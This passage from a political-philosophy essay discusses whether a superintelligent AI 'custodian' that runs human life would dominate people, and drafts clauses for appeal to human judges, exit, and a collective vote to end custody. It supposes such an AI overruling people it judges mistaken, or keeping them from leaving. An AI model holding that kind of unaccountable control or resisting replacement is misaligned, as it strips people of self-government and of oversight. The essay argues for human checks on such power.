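The fourth step in Sparrow's argument comes from the people who worry about superintelligence. They want to make it friendly because they doubt that anyone could restrain it, so they can hardly reject this step.

Pettit also offers an *eyeball test*, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would worry about how it might react to their plans. A comedian might cut a joke about the custodian even though it had never punished anyone for joking.

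Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. The narrower consequence for someone drafting a list of duties is that no such list can make people free if only the custodian's goodwill enforces it.

### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow argues that a custodian built with a permanent desire to serve people would still dominate them, because it could interfere if it wanted to, but admits that this case strains republican ideas about freedom. Sparrow accepts that people would remain free if the design made it impossible for the AI to act against their interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also preserve any mistake in them. If the makers' idea of serving people included stopping people from leaving, the custodian would never reconsider it. This problem remains even if, contrary to Sparrow's view, a reliably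 kind AI would leave people free.

Alternatively, the AI could carry out human decisions and make none of its own. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But if they voted to reduce its power and it disagreed, they would depend on its willingness to comply. Obedience also creates a second problem, which Sparrow does not pursue. If the custodian obeys the majority of the town, that majority gains a superintelligence's power over everyone else, so courts would have to limit people's orders as well as the custodian's actions.

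People might also agree to custody. Sparrow accepts that they could have reason to in some circumstances, but calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise. Consent can make custody less of an imposition at the start, but it protects people later only if they can withdraw it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's freedom does not include selling himself into slavery, because the sale would give up the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Staying in custody would not count as consent either. In 1748 David Hume compared a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and does not accept the captain's authority just because he stays aboard rather than jump into the sea. Children born under custody would also be there without having agreed to it.

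The Ecological Citizen objects to the idea of an "ancient contract" between people and farm animals, partly because the animals never agreed to one and partly because even hostile parties can make a contract. It prefers a covenant, which rests on the keeper's care and affection. People under a custodian have reason to want a contract because it can work between hostile parties. They could rely on it without trusting the custodian if somebody else enforced it, while a covenant would leave them depending on the custodian's virtue.

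The most basic disagreement is about what freedom is. On the *negative liberty* view, people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so a custodian that leaves them alone does not reduce their freedom. Sparrow objects that this view ignores inequalities of power. He suspects it appeals to writers on friendly AI because powerful technology companies and their founders fund some of their work. That suspicion may be fair, but it does not show that the view is false.

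Sparrow's better answer is that employees and women who have to anticipate a powerful man's moods change their behaviour before he does anything. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, can accept this because they count likely future interference as a loss of freedom now. They would say that a custodian almost certain never to interfere takes away almost no freedom, while Pettit would say that it still dominates people.

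A drafter does not have to choose between the two accounts. People have no good way to measure how likely a superintelligence is to interfere, so both give them reason to want checks on it. Pettit's definition also allows domination to come in degrees. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that nobody is ever free in Pettit's sense, because enough citizens acting together could overpower any one of them. But a custodian could act alone, whereas a mob has to recruit members and get past the police. If people controlled some of what the custodian needed to act, it would dominate them less, even if they could not remove its power entirely.

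### Protecting welfare and granting rights

*AI welfare vs. AI rights* distinguishes a welfare approach, which treats beings as recipients of care who need outside protection, from a rights approach, which treats them as agents who control their own lives. The post argues that capable AIs should have legal rights, using the model of human adults, whose well-being depends mostly on being free to choose a job, own property and live where they like. If this is true of adults, a custodian that only protected them would fail them even on welfare grounds.

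Commenters on the post object that many rights are protections. Campaigners against slavery demanded rights, and one commenter considers the right not to be tortured more important than the right to vote or start a business. Both points are sound. Rights and welfare can give people the same protections, but they differ partly in what may outweigh those protections. Browning and Veit explain that a welfare position, unlike a rights position, lets enough benefit to others justify a harm. A custodian that cared only about total welfare could imprison an innocent man to calm a frightened town.

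The other difference is who controls the duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a person with a right can insist on someone else's duty, waive it or go to court over it. British law requires a farmer to feed a pig, but the pig can do none of these things, so an inspector or prosecutor has to act for it. Suppose the custodian must keep a flat warm and the heating fails. A tenant who has only protection must wait for an inspector to notice, while one who has a right can sue, or waive the repair in return for something she wants more, such as a new window.

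### Appeal and exit

Appeals against the custodian's decisions should go to human judges whom the custodian does not choose, pay or advise. The custodian should wait for their ruling before it acts, because winning an appeal does little for a family whose house has already been demolished.

The number of cases could be manageable. If the custodian makes 100 decisions a day that affect each of the town's 10,000 residents, such as when to send a delivery or close a road, it makes a million a day. If residents appeal against one in 100,000, the judges receive ten cases a day, or 3,650 a year. Eighteen judges could hear them at about 200 cases each, and fewer would be needed if one ruling on a general rule settled many complaints.

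It is harder to say what judges should do when they cannot follow the custodian's reasons. The appeal is worthless if they accept whatever they don't understand, but by rejecting it they may lose something like the antifungal in Conitzer's ant story. They should normally reject it, though they could allow a small trial that people can reverse, with volunteers who know that nobody fully understands the plan.

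*Anyone may appeal against a decision that affects them to human judges whom the custodian does not choose, pay or advise. The custodian explains its reasons and obeys the ruling. It waits for that ruling unless delay would endanger lives. If the judges cannot follow its reasons, they may allow only a trial that people can reverse, with volunteers.*

Appeals help people who want to change what the custodian does, but some will want to get away from it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members of a failing organisation can complain or leave, and that managers may listen more closely to complaints when leaving is possible. Leaving can also weaken the complaints, because the most dissatisfied members may go first. So a custodian that let its critics leave might hear fewer complaints and have less reason to improve.

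The Ecological Citizen's eight freedoms do not include leaving. The proposal defines freedom as support to become what one is, not as going wherever one pleases. By this definition, a hen in a guarded yard is free, while a hen loose among foxes soon loses both her freedom and her life. The definition is sensible for hens, but a custodian could use it to call a locked town free. Humans would be safer with Lady Hale's test in the *Cheshire West* case, which was whether people could move away.

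To be able to leave the custodian, people need land that it does not control and the tools and knowledge to live there. Moving between two towns that it runs is not enough. Many who leave would die sooner than if they had stayed, and their children would bear risks that only the parents had accepted. The clause can reduce this unfairness by letting anyone return and by letting children ask a human court for the custodian's medical help. People living outside the custodian's control should also remain under human law, since one of them might try to make a biological weapon.

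*Anyone may end a conversation with the custodian, move elsewhere or leave its care altogether. People keep land outside its control, large and fertile enough for those who leave. The custodian may not follow them there, or make life worse for their families at home. They may return whenever they like. Their children may use its medical care if they or a human court ask for it, and may choose for themselves where to live once they grow up.*

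### Care or a political settlement

Adding clauses on being heard, appealing decisions and leaving does not by itself turn a list of caring duties into a constitution, because good human care already includes all three. A hospital has a complaints office, patients can ask for a second opinion, and a competent adult can leave against medical advice.

But a hospital's promises are credible because a higher authority can enforce them. If its guards lock a patient in, she can call the police, and a judge can order her release. A custodian that controlled the conditions of human life would have no such authority above it. The clauses on appeal and exit would have to create one, with its own judges, land and means of enforcement, which makes them a political settlement. Unless people could enforce those clauses, they would still depend on the custodian's kindness, and being able to enforce them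 would mean that the custodian no longer had complete control over their lives.

A settlement would also need a way for people to end custody together, since an appeal challenges only a particular decision and leaving frees only those who leave. People could vote at fixed intervals on whether to keep the custodian, which would not organise the vote or campaign in it. They would need to keep enough skill to run their own affairs, because otherwise ending custody would lead to collapse. They might also vote foolishly, and a custodian that cared about them would find it painful to stand aside. But if it were allowed to overrule them whenever they were wrong, they would not govern themselves, and peaceful attempts to replace it would be normal human behaviour with no chance of success.

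Neither animal list covers staying alive, being heard or being able to leave, and for people that omission is dangerous. The ban on killing is the easiest new clause for the custodian to keep, because it could do so alone and from the first day. The clauses on voice, appeal and exit depend on institutions that people would have to build before handing over control, while they could still refuse.
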